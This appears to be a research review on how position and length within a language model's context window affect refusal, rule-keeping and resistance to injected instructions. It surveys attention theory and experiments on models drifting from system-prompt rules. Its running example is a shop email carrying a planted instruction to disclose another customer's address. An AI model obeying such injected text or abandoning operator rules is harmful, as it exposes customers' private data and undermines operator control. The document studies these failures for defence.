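# How position within the context window affects whether safety behavior holds

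## What position in the context window means, and which safety behaviors depend on it

A large language model writes its reply one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). Before writing each token, it reads the context window, a single sequence that holds everything the developer, the user and any connected software have supplied. Every model limits the window's size, to about 4,000 tokens in some widely used models of 2023 and a million or more in some recent ones.

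A position effect is a change in a model's output caused by moving a passage within the context window without changing its wording. Much of the research is on reading comprehension, specifically whether a model finds a fact as reliably in the middle of a long input as at its edges. Position also matters for safety, because the text that safety behavior depends on can appear in different parts of the window. A developer's rule is usually at the very start, a harmful request may come after fifty pages of harmless material, and an instruction that a stranger has hidden in a web page appears wherever that page is inserted.

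### What the model receives

Suppose an online shop uses a model to help its staff with customer email. An employee has already asked one question and now wants a summary of a new email. When the model begins its reply, its context might look like this (the token counts are invented and total 10,000).

| Stretch of the context | Role | Tokens | Relative position |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt: the shop's instructions, including a rule never to disclose a customer's address | system | 400 | 0–4% |
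| The employee's earlier question and the model's answer | user, assistant | 600 | 4–10% |
| The shop's returns policy, which a search system retrieved and pasted in | user | 5,000 | 10–60% |
| The current request, to summarize the newest email | user | 100 | 60–61% |
| The model's call to a mail-reading tool | assistant | 100 | 61–62% |
| The tool's result: the email, whose sender has hidden in it an instruction to reveal another customer's address | tool | 3,800 | 62–100% |
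| A marker that opens the assistant's turn, after which the reply begins | assistant | a few | 100% |

The system prompt is text from the developer or operator, placed before the conversation. The chat template adds fixed marker tokens that separate system, user, tool and assistant text. A person would see these as documents by different authors, but the model receives a single sequence of tokens. Only the markers, the wording and the position distinguish an operator's rule from a stranger's instruction.

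### Position, length, distance and role

Relative position is how far into the context a passage is, from 0% at the start to 100% at the end, just before the reply. If the shop's rule begins at token 200 of a 10,000-token context, its relative position is 2%. Experimenters usually vary relative position with filler, which is harmless text that lengthens the context or moves a passage within it. Total length, distance to the reply and role tend to change at the same time, so a careless experimenter can attribute to position an effect that one of these caused.

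Length can hurt performance even where position no longer does. If the shop's conversation grows to 100,000 tokens, the rule's relative position moves only from 2% to 0.2%, but ten times as much text now surrounds it. *GPT-5 vs Other LLMs in Long Short-Context Performance* (2026) reports that newer models have largely overcome their old weakness in the middle of the context, but accuracy on its depression-detection task still fell to roughly 50–53% once inputs passed about 70,000 tokens.

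Distance is the number of tokens between a passage and the reply. It equals (1 − p) × L, where L is the total length and p is the relative position as a fraction. The shop's rule is 9,800 tokens from the reply in the short conversation and 99,800 in the long one. At any single length, position determines distance, so researchers can tell the two apart only by varying the length.

Role is the label on a piece of text (system, user or tool), and in ordinary use it goes together with position, because system text comes first and user or tool text comes last. In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou (2025) moved an identical block of five worked examples among four positions, the start and end of the system prompt and the start and end of the user's message. Across ten open models and eight tasks, the early positions usually gave the best accuracy. But moving the block from the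 system prompt to the end of the user's message changes both its role and its position, so that comparison can't separate their effects. On arithmetic problems, the same move cut the share of improved answers from 42% to 11% for a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters, but raised it from 21.5% to 88% for one with 70 billion.

### The safety behaviors at issue

Three safety behaviors could depend on position. The first is refusing harmful requests. Models learn this mostly in training, so the context need not contain a rule against the request, and it is the request's position that varies. The second is keeping a standing rule, an instruction that someone gives once, usually in the system prompt, and that should hold for the whole session. The rule stays in the same place, so replies get further from it as the conversation grows. The third is ignoring injected text, meaning instructions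 that an outsider has planted in material the model reads, like the hidden line in the shop's email. Injected text should have no influence at any position.

Researchers measure these behaviors mainly with two rates. The refusal rate is the share of requests a model declines, and the attack success rate is the share of trials in which the model does what an attacker wanted. Neither rate shows why an outcome occurred. A model may decline a request because it recognized a danger or because it lost track of the text, and an attack may fail because the model resisted the planted line or because it missed it.

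The position of a fact in the context window can affect whether a model declines to answer a harmless question about it. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, inserted invented facts into Balzac's novels and questioned four commercial-scale models about them, once with an ordinary prompt and once with an added instruction to admit ignorance if the text held no answer. At its full input length, ChatGPT-5-mini answered 89% of simple look-up questions correctly under the ordinary prompt but 72% under the cautious one, because it declined to answer questions about facts that were in the text. Someone who saw only the refusal rate could mistake these failures for appropriate caution. They clustered where the facts stood in the middle or later part of the text and the input filled more than 60% of the window.

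### The U-shaped curve of 2023

In *Lost in the Middle*, the best-known measurement of position effects, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) paired each of 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google with the Wikipedia paragraph that answers it. They placed that paragraph among 9, 19 or 29 distractors, passages of at most 100 tokens that a search system ranked as most relevant to the question but that did not contain the answer. Then they moved the paragraph with the answer from the front of the list to the back. They counted an output as correct if it contained one of the accepted answers.

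With 20 documents, about 3,000 to 3,500 tokens depending on the model, accuracy came out as follows.

| Place of the right document | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude-1.3 | MPT-30B-Instruct | LongChat-13B (16K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 75.8% | 59.9% | 53.7% | 68.6% |
| 5th | 57.2% | 55.9% | 51.8% | 57.4% |
| 10th | 53.8% | 56.8% | 52.2% | 55.3% |
| 15th | 55.4% | 57.2% | 52.7% | 52.5% |
| 20th | 63.2% | 60.1% | 56.3% | 55.0% |

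GPT-3.5-Turbo shows the U-shaped curve most clearly. It answered 56.1% of the questions correctly from memory, with no documents, and 88.3% with only the right document. When the right document was tenth of twenty, it did slightly worse than with no documents. A version of the model with a context window four times as large produced almost the same curve. The U shape also remained when the experimenters shuffled the distractors or replaced them with random Wikipedia passages.

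The names for the parts of this curve are primacy (a stronger influence of text at the start), recency (a stronger influence of text at the end) and middle loss (a weaker influence of text between them). Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, turned them into numbers. Write F, M and L for accuracy with the relevant text first, in the middle and last:

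- primacy = F − M
- recency = L − M
- middle loss = (F − M) + (L − M) if both differences are positive, and 0 otherwise

With the tenth document as the middle, GPT-3.5-Turbo has a primacy of 22.0 points, a recency of 9.4 and a middle loss of 31.4. Claude-1.3 has a middle loss of only 6.4. LongChat has a primacy of 13.3 and a recency of −0.3, so it has no middle loss. It performed better at the start than in the middle, but no better at the end.

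In the original experiment, the effect of position varied by model and task. Liu and colleagues also found that Llama-2 models with 7 billion parameters were more accurate only when the relevant information was near the end of the context, while the versions with 13 and 70 billion were more accurate when it was near either end. On a simpler task, finding the partner of a random string in a list of up to 300 pairs, Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every position, but the version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with the larger context window fell to 45.6% at its worst. When the researchers put the string to look for before the list as well as after it, every model became nearly perfect. Putting the question both before and after the documents barely changed how accuracy varied with position on the document questions.

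### Other shapes

Later studies disagreed about whether middle loss existed, and Veseli and colleagues suspected that input length was the reason. A text of 32,000 tokens can fill one model's window but only a quarter of another's, so they measured length as a fraction of the maximum window. They tested six open models, with windows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, at fractions from 6% to 100%. Middle loss was strongest when the input filled up to half the window. Beyond that point, the advantage for text at the start faded while the advantage for text at the end remained, and eventually accuracy mostly rose as the text got closer to the end. With a full window, Llama-3-70B did best on text at the end, worse on the middle and worst on the start.

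Results from a broader benchmark are consistent with this. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) placed facts at six evenly spaced depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally did best with facts near the end. In long inputs, models often did better with facts in the middle than at the start, although some, including Llama-3, still tended to favor the start.

A bias toward the end of the context would put safety rules in a system prompt at a disadvantage, since they usually come at the start, but there is also good evidence of a bias toward the start. In *Lost at the End*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked models that read both images and text questions about pictures, and supplied retrieved passages to answer from. For each question, they varied only the position of the passage containing the answer. With ten passages, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 45.2% of questions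 correctly on one benchmark when that passage came first, 32.3% when it was in the middle and 28.6% when it came last. Across three models and two benchmarks, accuracy was 16 to 26 points higher with the passage first than with it last, and in five of the six combinations accuracy did not recover at the end. Removing the picture did not shrink the gap. The gap was smaller, at 10.5 points, in a larger model with 32 billion parameters. Ten short passages presumably fill little of these models' windows, a condition under which the account based on relative length predicts a recovery at the end, so that account cannot fully explain the effect of position.

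Of the four models Ebrahimzadeh and Salili tested, Gemini-2.5-flash and Deepseek-v3.2-chat found the inserted facts almost perfectly at every depth, in Gemini's case in inputs of up to a million tokens. ChatGPT-5-mini's accuracy dropped to about 80% when the facts were exactly halfway through the input. Claude-4.5-haiku showed the older U-shaped pattern, with accuracy on questions that required an inference falling to nearly 50% in the middle. *Lost in the Middle* therefore no longer describes models in general, but it is still accurate for some. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) similarly concludes from the earlier literature that the shape and severity of the effect vary with the model, the input length and the task.

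Wording also matters, even in prompts of a few lines. Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, showed a small Gemma 4 model two short documents that recommended different answers, and swapped their order, labels and answers to separate the effects of each. The model leaned toward the first document in all ten conditions, but how far it leaned depended on the phrasing. Moving an answer from the second document to the first multiplied its odds by about 1.4 in one condition and by nearly 6 in another. When order competed with a label such as "official guideline" or "team update", the label had about four times the effect. That exact ratio deserves little weight, because the experiment used only 13 pairs of answer words and one small model. The variation between conditions is a good reason to distrust any position effect measured with a single template.

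### Why finding facts does not settle the matter

These curves are weak evidence about safety, because the tasks differ in what they require of the model. A model with strong primacy may still break rules placed at the start, and a model with middle loss may still follow text injected in the middle.

When someone asks who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, the question itself indicates which passage the model has to find, but nothing in the shop employee's request for a summary indicates that the rule about addresses applies. The model has to apply that rule without a reminder, while an email a few hundred tokens away may tell it to do the opposite. Most of the distractors in the experiments above were only irrelevant or unhelpful. Fitch's conflicting documents are closer to the shop's situation, and there a label had more effect than order.

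There is also some direct evidence that models that recall facts well don't necessarily follow instructions well. Yen and colleagues had models answer questions from long inputs and cite their sources in a required format. They found that correct answers and valid citations were not strongly correlated across 35 models, and concluded that recalling facts and following instructions in long contexts are distinct capabilities. Citation format has little to do with safety, but a model has to follow it throughout a reply, as it would a standing rule.

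Refusal differs again because the model has to recognize that a request is harmful, possibly without any text in the context that identifies it as such. With injected text, a model's ability to find information can work against safety. A model that finds a fact equally well at every depth of a novel can presumably find a planted instruction at every depth too, but its consistent retrieval doesn't show whether it will obey that instruction.

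## Why a transformer weighs text differently by position

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a vector, its hidden state, and updates these vectors through a stack of layers. Most of the computation in a layer handles each token separately, and only attention moves information between tokens. A rule at the start of the context can therefore affect a reply thousands of tokens later only through attention, either directly or through the tokens in between.

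### Attention and dilution

Each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. For the token it is updating, a head computes a score for every token it can read. The score s_j for token j is the dot product of two vectors, a query computed from the token being updated and a key computed from token j, divided by a constant. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

weight on token j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_n))

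The weights are all positive and add up to 1. The head uses them to average a third set of vectors, the values, and the result updates the hidden state.

Because the weights add up to 1, extra text takes attention away from the text already there. This is dilution. Suppose a rule has P tokens and each of them scores d higher than each of N other tokens. If the others score s, a rule token adds e^(s+d) to the denominator and any other token adds e^s. The factor e^s cancels, which leaves

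rule's share of attention = P·e^d / (P·e^d + N)

With P = 200 and d = 3, the rule gets as much attention as about 4,017 ordinary tokens. That is 69% of the attention when the context contains 1,800 other tokens and 4% when it contains 99,800.

| Other tokens (N) | Share if d = 0 | Share if d = 3 | Share if d = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 10% | 69% | 99% |
| 9,800 | 2% | 29% | 96% |
| 99,800 | 0.2% | 4% | 69% |

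The rule would need an advantage of about 7 instead of 3 to keep its 69% in the longest context. The formula does not include the rule's position, so dilution on its own is an effect of length.

The content of the other text matters more than its length. If 200 of the 1,800 other tokens also scored 3 higher than the rest, the rule's share of attention would fall from 69% to 42%, because those 200 tokens would receive as much attention as 4,000 tokens of filler.

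The formula assumes that d stays the same as the context grows, which may not hold in a trained model. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) proves a more general limit. If the highest and lowest attention scores differ by at most Δ, a prompt of P tokens can get a share of attention no larger than P·e^Δ divided by the number of readable tokens. In Pythia-160m, a small research model, the median difference was about 2 before training, so the limit falls quickly as the context grows. After training, the difference was 17 to 18 in the early layers, and e^17 is about 24 million. A head with scores that far apart could keep almost all of its attention on a rule in a context of any practical length. A model can therefore learn to offset the tendency toward dilution, but how much it does so has to be measured.

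### The causal mask favors early text

Models that generate text from left to right use a causal mask, which sets each token's attention weight on all later tokens to zero. The first token can attend only to itself, the second to itself and the first, and the last to every token in the context.

If each token in a four-token context spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it, the last token's hidden state after one layer is a quarter of each token. The second layer averages the four hidden states from the first. Token 1 makes up all of the first state, half of the second, a third of the third and a quarter of the fourth, while token 4 appears only in the fourth. After two layers, tokens 1 to 4 therefore make up 52%, 27%, 15% and 6% of the last hidden state. Token 1 has the largest share, even though attention was even in both layers, because there are more routes from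 it to the last position.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, worked out the same calculation for long texts and any number of layers. Let x be relative position as a fraction and H the number of layers. With even attention, the density of influence on the last token is

(ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!

The density averages 1 over the whole text, so a value of 2 means twice the average influence. With one layer, the density is 1 everywhere. Each additional layer lets information from position x pass through a later position z before reaching the end. A token at z spreads its attention evenly over a stretch of length z, so each point in that stretch gets a weight of 1/z. Adding up 1/z over all z from x to 1 gives a density of ln(1/x) for two layers, and repeating the step gives half the square of ln(1/x) for three.

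For H = 3, the density is about 10.6 at x = 0.01, 0.24 at x = 0.5, and below 0.01 at x = 0.9, so text near the start has about 44 times the influence of text in the middle. With 24 layers, the formula gives a density of about 10⁻²⁶ in the middle, which is effectively zero.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that the drift toward the start occurs even when attention isn't spread evenly. They analyzed a network made only of attention layers with bounded weights. As the number of layers grows, the last token's dependence on the first token approaches 100%, whatever the text contains. This happens because softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero. At each layer, every token that can read token j gives at least a small weight ε to each of the j − 1 tokens before token j, and the mask guarantees that those earlier tokens contain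 nothing about token j. Each layer therefore multiplies token j's share by at most 1 − (j − 1)ε. The first token is the only one whose share doesn't shrink this way, because no tokens come before it. Restricting each token to a window of recent ones slows the shift toward the first token but doesn't prevent it.

Taken literally, the theorem would make a very deep model's reply depend on its first token alone, and no useful model behaves like that.

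### Residual connections and position encoding favor late text

Residual connections add each layer's output to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so part of the last token's own vector reaches the top of the stack without any averaging.

Chowdhury added this direct route to the calculation. If attention supplies a fraction α of the mixture at each of H layers, the last token keeps (1 − α)^H of the influence through the direct route. The rest is a blend of the densities for one layer, two layers and so on up to H. With three layers and α = 0.5, the last token keeps 12.5%, and the density elsewhere is 3.4 at x = 0.01, 0.67 in the middle and 0.42 at x = 0.9.

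Influence falls from the start of the text to the second-last token, then jumps at the last one, so the right arm of the U is only one token wide. That is too narrow to explain why GPT-3.5-Turbo answered better when the answer was in the last of twenty documents than when it was in the tenth. Chowdhury attributes the wider arm to training, which in a small Qwen2 model had spread the advantage over roughly the last 10–15% of the text.

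Position encoding also pulls attention toward late text. Rotary position encoding (RoPE), a widely used method, rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its token's position, so their score depends on how far apart the two tokens are. Different parts of the vector rotate at different speeds, the slowest at roughly 1/10,000 of a radian per token. If a query and a key would point in the same direction without rotation, then at the slowest speed a distance of 1,000 tokens lowers their score by only 0.5%, but a distance of 10,000 lowers it by 46%.

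Wu and colleagues proved that, if a model relies on these slow parts, RoPE makes attention weights fall with distance. The fall is gentler than under ALiBi, which subtracts a fixed penalty from the attention score for each token of distance. They also found that stacking layers counteracts the fall under both methods, because more routes lead to the end from a distant token than from a near one. With an ALiBi penalty of m per token and t layers, the most influential token is about t/(e^m − 1) tokens from the end, or about 3,000 tokens for m = 0.01 and 30 layers. More layers move this position toward the start, and a larger penalty moves it toward the end.

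In untrained networks, though, RoPE seems to have no effect. Chowdhury measured the influence of each input position in a 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights and got nearly the same profile with and without RoPE. Random queries and keys are just as random after a rotation, so distance can only have an effect once training has given them some structure.

*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) combines the three forces in one model. The mask moves influence toward the start, while residual connections and recency-favoring position encodings move it toward the end. Text in the middle can have the least influence because it has fewer routes to the reply than early text and is further from the reply than late text. The balance between the forces determines whether this dip occurs and how deep it is.

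### Theory against measured influence

Herasimchyk and colleagues also revisited the collapse that Wu and colleagues had proved. They showed that the outcome as depth increases depends on the sum over all layers of λ_t, the weight of attention relative to the residual connection in layer t. If the sum is infinite, everything still collapses onto the first token, but if it is finite, later tokens keep some influence. A residual connection is therefore not enough by itself to prevent collapse. Collapse still happens eventually with a constant λ_t of one half, but not if λ_t shrinks like 1/t².

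Real models have a few dozen layers, and the theorem doesn't show that their weights would satisfy the finite-sum condition if the stack continued forever. More useful evidence comes from models at their actual depth. Herasimchyk and colleagues estimated λ_t for each layer of ten models, with 3 billion to 176 billion parameters, from the relative sizes of the attention output and the hidden state. They used these estimates to predict how much each input position influences the next token. For comparison, they measured how strongly that token's probability responded to small changes in each input vector.

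The researchers scored each prediction by the average distance its influence would have to move to match the measured profile, as a fraction of the context length. Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, the average error was 0.62 for the attention-only theory, 0.60 with λ fixed at one half, and 0.09 with the estimated weights. Since the attention-only theory puts almost all the influence on the first token, an error of 0.62 implies that the measured influence is centered a little past the middle of the context. When they strengthened or weakened attention inside six of the models, the balance between early and late text changed in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons.

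Most of these tests used contexts of only 256 tokens, though some used 2,048. They explain why large models don't collapse onto the first token but not why models fail to find a fact, and the paper leaves that connection to future work.

Researchers agree less on whether a U-shape is built into the architecture. Chowdhury's untrained Qwen2 model already had one, and the formula predicted the ranking of positions almost perfectly. After ordinary training, the gap between the strongest and weakest positions grew from a factor of about 100 to about 1,000. Chowdhury concludes that the structure of deep transformers makes the U-shape inevitable.

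That claim seems too strong. In *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, Huan and Yuan (2026) allowed for general weights and found that neither the causal mask nor residual connections force a U-shape. They could derive one only under extra conditions on the model's parameters and the data. Wu and colleagues trained small networks to retrieve a label from a list of eight items and saw a U-shape in accuracy only when the training data concentrated the answers at both ends of the list. Some large models, such as the Gemini model that Ebrahimzadeh and Salili tested, find facts almost perfectly at every depth. A model's sensitivity to its input can apparently be very uneven across positions while its accuracy stays flat, which fits Chowdhury's caveat that this sensitivity does not directly measure retrieval.

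*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* reports how much each position contributed, layer by layer, to the predicted next word in four models, including Llama-3-8B, mostly in windows of ten words. In the early layers, the last fifth of the window accounted for 30–40% of the prediction. In the final layer, almost everything came from the word immediately before the predicted one. The contribution of the first fifth peaked in the early layers and then declined, whereas in the theory early text gains influence with every layer. Both can be true because the theory follows the original input tokens, while this study measured the hidden states at each layer. By the late layers, the hidden state in the last position can already contain what attention has collected from the start of the window. Scrambling the words barely changed how much each position contributed, so the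 pattern reflects the model more than the text.

### Attention sinks

In trained models, many attention heads put a large share of their weight on the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. A common explanation is that a head's softmax weights must add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant.

The location of sinks fits the analysis of the mask. Earlier experiments cited by Wu and colleagues found the sink on the first token of the whole text, even when each token could read only a window of recent ones. When a block of opening tokens could all read one another, every token in the block became a sink. Replacing softmax with a function that can produce weights of exactly zero weakened the sinks.

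Attention weight is a poor measure of influence, partly because a sink receives attention without passing on much information. A head's output depends as much on the vectors it averages as on the weights it gives them, so a large weight on an uninformative vector changes little. A token with a small weight can also have influence, because information can travel through intermediate tokens. For example, a model answering the shop employee's request to summarize an email may give almost no attention to the rule about addresses and still be influenced by it, because the hidden states of the request already contain information from the rule. Xiang calls this relay. In the trained Pythia-160m, relay accounted for about half of what remained of a prompt in the deeper layers after a thousand tokens.

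For both reasons, the 4% share of attention in the worked example shouldn't be read as 4% of the influence on the reply. Xiang found that, except during a short period early in training, the raw attention on a prompt didn't predict how fast its trace faded. Before that period, raw attention didn't capture the relay, and afterward sinks dominated the weights.

### How quickly a prompt's trace fades

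In October 2026, Xiang published a direct measurement of what remains of a prompt's effect on a model's hidden states as text accumulates. Xiang gave a model two different prompts, each followed by the same human-written passage. Because the passage was identical, any difference between the hidden states had to come from the prompts. Xiang tracked the part of this difference that was consistent across several passages, token by token.

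The difference shrank roughly as a power law, t^(−α), where t is the number of tokens since the prompt. Beyond the first few layers, α was about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models. At those rates, the difference at 1,000 tokens is 20–28% of what it was at 100. In untrained versions of the same models, α was only about 0.2 to 0.5, so training made the difference fade faster. The size of the original difference hardly affected the rate. In the trained Pythia-160m, α was 0.70 when the prompts were two unrelated sentences and 0.69 when they differed by one word.

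Dilution appears to be a large part of the cause. When Xiang raised the prompt's attention scores just enough to offset the dilution that even attention would cause, the exponent in a late layer of that model fell from 0.65 to 0.25. Fading accelerated within the first billion or so tokens of training, when the first token still got at most 0.3% of the attention in the layers measured, so attention sinks didn't start the process.

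These exponents may not apply to a deployed assistant. The largest model had about 1.5 billion parameters, the prompts were typically under 35 tokens, and the passages ended at about 2,000 tokens. The exponents came from models that weren't trained to follow instructions, and Xiang notes that a model trained on dialogue might lose its system prompt at a different rate. In the Qwen models, fading slowed in many layers toward the end of the range, so extending the power law to 100,000 tokens would be a guess. Because the prompt always came first, its distance from the reply grew with the total length, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

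Xiang also proved that the trace must eventually fade about as fast as 1/t, apart from logarithmic factors, but for trained models the constant in that bound is so large that the bound is uninformative at the lengths measured. The exponents are empirical, and no theory yet predicts them.

Fixing the passage also prevents the prompt from influencing later text through the model's own replies, which become part of its context in ordinary use. When Xiang let models write freely, a simple classifier given only a short stretch of output from 512 tokens in could still identify the prompt's language more than 80% of the time, but it could no longer detect a changed detail, a paraphrase or a change of genre. The language persisted because the first words were in the prompt's language and each later word followed from text already in that language. A standing rule could persist in the same way if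 it visibly shapes every reply, as a rule about language does. A rule never to disclose an address, however, leaves no trace in replies where addresses don't come up.

### A U-shape without attention

Mamba is a language model design without attention. It reads tokens one at a time and updates a fixed-size memory. In *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) gave Falcon Mamba 7B lists of 8 to 128 short statements such as "Mike likes Sara" and then asked it to complete one of them. Accuracy was highest for statements at the start and end of the list and lowest for those in the middle.

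The causes were different from those in a transformer. Recency came from decay, since each update multiplies the old contents of the memory by a factor that is usually below 1. Primacy came from a small set of memory channels that hardly decay at all. Blocking these channels from carrying the first statement forward made the model recall it much less often, while blocking the same number of random channels had little effect. Inserting random tokens before the question lowered accuracy, especially for the most recent statements. The dip in the middle of the list was deeper when every statement used the same verb.

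If a model breaks rules most often when they are in the middle of its context, the U-shaped compliance curve alone wouldn't show that the causal mask and residual connections are responsible, or that a remedy aimed at attention would work.

### What the theories leave open about safety

All of these theories concern how much a passage influences the output, but safety depends on what kind of influence it has. High sensitivity to a rule means that changing the rule's tokens would change the reply, not that the reply obeys the rule. If a harmful request is in a position with little influence, the model could comply because the request doesn't trigger a refusal, or it could overlook the request and give a harmless non-answer.

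The theories also treat the context as uniform text. They leave out the chat template, the difference between an operator and a stranger, and any training that teaches a model to prefer one over the other. Such training could raise the attention scores of system text enough to outweigh dilution. It could also teach a model to give little weight to instructions inside tool results, wherever they appear.

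Dilution comes closest to predicting safety behavior. If a rule's score advantage stays the same, its share of attention must fall as a conversation grows, and researchers have observed models drifting away from their system prompts within a few turns. But the formula gives no threshold at which a model starts to break the rule. A model may follow a rule that gets 4% of the attention if nothing else in the context bears on the decision, yet break one that gets 42% if another instruction conflicts with it.

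When two passages conflict, the theories predict different effects of position. In the shop's conversation, the rule about addresses is near the start and the planted instruction is in the email near the end. The causal mask favors the rule, while residual connections and rotary encoding favor the email. Which effect is stronger depends on the model, its depth and the length of the context, and the wording and role of each passage could outweigh both.

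## How standing rules lose force as a conversation grows, and what restating them does

Several experiments have found that models follow standing rules, such as the online shop's ban on disclosing addresses, less reliably as a conversation goes on. Researchers disagree about the cause. The cause matters because a remedy for dilution may do little to stop a model from imitating its own earlier replies.

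### Drift within eight rounds

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, drawn from a set of 100, with instructions such as to play a character, use a fixed answer format or reply only in French.

To measure how well a copy was following its prompt in a given round, the researchers went back to that point in the finished conversation, replaced the other speaker's message with a test question and had the copy answer it. A short program scored the answer from 0 to 1, for instance by estimating the probability that it was in French. The test question never became part of the conversation, so it couldn't remind the copy of its rule in later rounds.

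In 200 eight-round conversations with another copy of itself, Llama-2-chat-70B followed its system prompt less and less as the rounds went on. It also gradually adopted the other copy's instructions, which it had never seen but apparently picked up from that copy's messages. GPT-3.5-Turbo followed its prompt more consistently, but its adherence still fell by about 10%.

Li and colleagues suspected that attention was the cause. In one attention head of the smaller Llama-2-7B, they tracked the share of attention that went to the system prompt over 12 conversations. The share stayed almost flat while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If the model had spread its attention evenly across all tokens, the share would have fallen steadily with each new token, regardless of who wrote it. They explain the difference geometrically, with a proof that in a simplified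 transformer the vectors of tokens the model generates stay close to the directions its prompt already spans, while another speaker's words can add new directions.

As they acknowledge, this shows only that attention and compliance fell together. Another possible cause is that models imitate whatever fills their context, which would explain why the chatbot adopted its partner's instructions.

### Prohibitions and requirements

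In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) tested whether rules that forbid something fade faster than rules that require something. Gamage ran 4,416 trials with 12 models from eight providers. In each trial, the model helps a software team investigate a connection failure. At turn 2, the user tells it to read a policy file and acknowledge the eight rules in it. The user then makes three specific requests, followed only by generic prompts to continue. At turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, the user asks for a detailed report on the incident, and a program checks the report against every rule by matching text. Most combinations of model, depth and condition had 30 trials.

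The trials had three arms, which differed only in the tools the model could call:

- The control arm had three basic tools.
- The dilution arm added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in total, for up to nine turns ending with the report.
- The padding arm added 20 descriptions with the same structure and slightly more tokens, but about monitoring probes instead of cloud operations. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B went through this arm.

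The best-known result comes from Mistral Large 3 in the control arm. The table gives the percentage of its reports that complied with each rule.

| Rule | Turn 5 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required: begin with "STATUS:" | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Required: include the incident number | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Required: end with an audit marker | 100 | 100 | 97 | 93 | 97 | 100 |
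| Forbidden: bullet points | 73 | 53 | 37 | 33 | 27 | 20 |
| Forbidden: code blocks | 100 | 93 | 73 | 77 | 80 | 53 |
| Forbidden: Markdown headers | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 97 | 87 |
| Forbidden: the word "however" | 100 | 90 | 97 | 97 | 93 | 100 |
| Forbidden: first person | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 |

Compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, but two of the required phrases appeared in every report. An operator who checked only for the incident number would have missed the decline. Gemma 4 31B used bullet points in only 2 of 363 trials and broke no other rule, so this kind of decay isn't inevitable in contexts of up to roughly 35,000 tokens.

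### One rule or a whole class of rules

Gamage's results support the claim that some prohibitions decay, which is narrower than the paper's conclusion that prohibitions decay and requirements persist. Mistral's compliance fell substantially for two of the five prohibitions but never dropped below 87% for the other three. In the control arm, Qwen 3.5's compliance with the bullet-point ban fell from 60% to 10%, but its compliance with the other four prohibitions stayed at 90% or above. The same model ended only 23–47% of its reports with the required audit marker, so it broke one requirement far more often than most prohibitions. Nemotron 120B's compliance with the bullet-point ban fell early and then fluctuated between 43% and 63%.

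The bullet-point ban is also an awkward example of a prohibition. Its full text in the policy file was "Use numbered lists only; never bullet points", which also requires numbered lists. Gamage classed it as equal in difficulty to including the incident number, but models tend to use bullets in long incident reports, whereas including a number takes only a few tokens. The two rules already differed by 27 points at turn 5.

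The paper's headline statistic, a p-value below 10⁻³³ for Mistral, comes from a test of whether prohibitions fail more often than requirements when depth and arm are held fixed. Prohibitions could fail more often without getting worse over time, so this result isn't evidence of decay. The evidence from the test of whether the gap widens with each turn is much weaker (p = 0.040 for Mistral), though that test pools all the prohibitions, which hides a steep fall in compliance with one of them.

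For eight of the models, Gamage recorded only whether a report broke at least one rule. In the control arm, the share of reports that did so rose from 3% at turn 5 to 47% at turn 25 for Llama 3.3 70B, and from 23% to 70% for Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-4.1 showed no clear trend. GPT-4o-mini broke at least one rule in every report from turn 5 onward, which is a failure to follow the rules at all rather than a loss of force over time.

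The eight rules are about formatting and don't protect anything. Gamage chose them because a program can check them exactly and safety training is unlikely to have covered them. The argument for their relevance is that "never use bullet points" and "never disclose internal hostnames" have the same structure, since both suppress something the model would otherwise produce. But a model may have learned in training to be careful with secrets and probably learned nothing comparable about bullets. Gamage proposes testing security rules directly as the next experiment.

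The rules also reached the model as a tool result, although the paper describes them as system-prompt instructions. Developers train models to distrust instructions in tool results, because an outsider may have planted them. Here the user had vouched for the file, but a model could still give it less weight than the operator's prompt. The experiment therefore measures how long a model follows rules from a file, and it might follow the same rules longer if they were in a system prompt.

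### Dilution, distance or imitation

Gamage attributes the decay to dilution but had no access to the models' attention weights. The padding arm, the most relevant evidence, fits poorly with an explanation based only on the amount of text. Cloud-tool descriptions raised the share of rule-breaking reports by 12.7 points in Gemini and 7.3 points in Llama. The padding was longer, but it reproduced 38% of the increase in Gemini and none of it in Llama. A version of dilution could still explain this if cloud-tool descriptions attract more attention than padding during a cloud-related investigation. However, with about 180 trials per arm, the 7.3-point increase in Llama could be chance, so the exact split between the effects of content and volume is unreliable.

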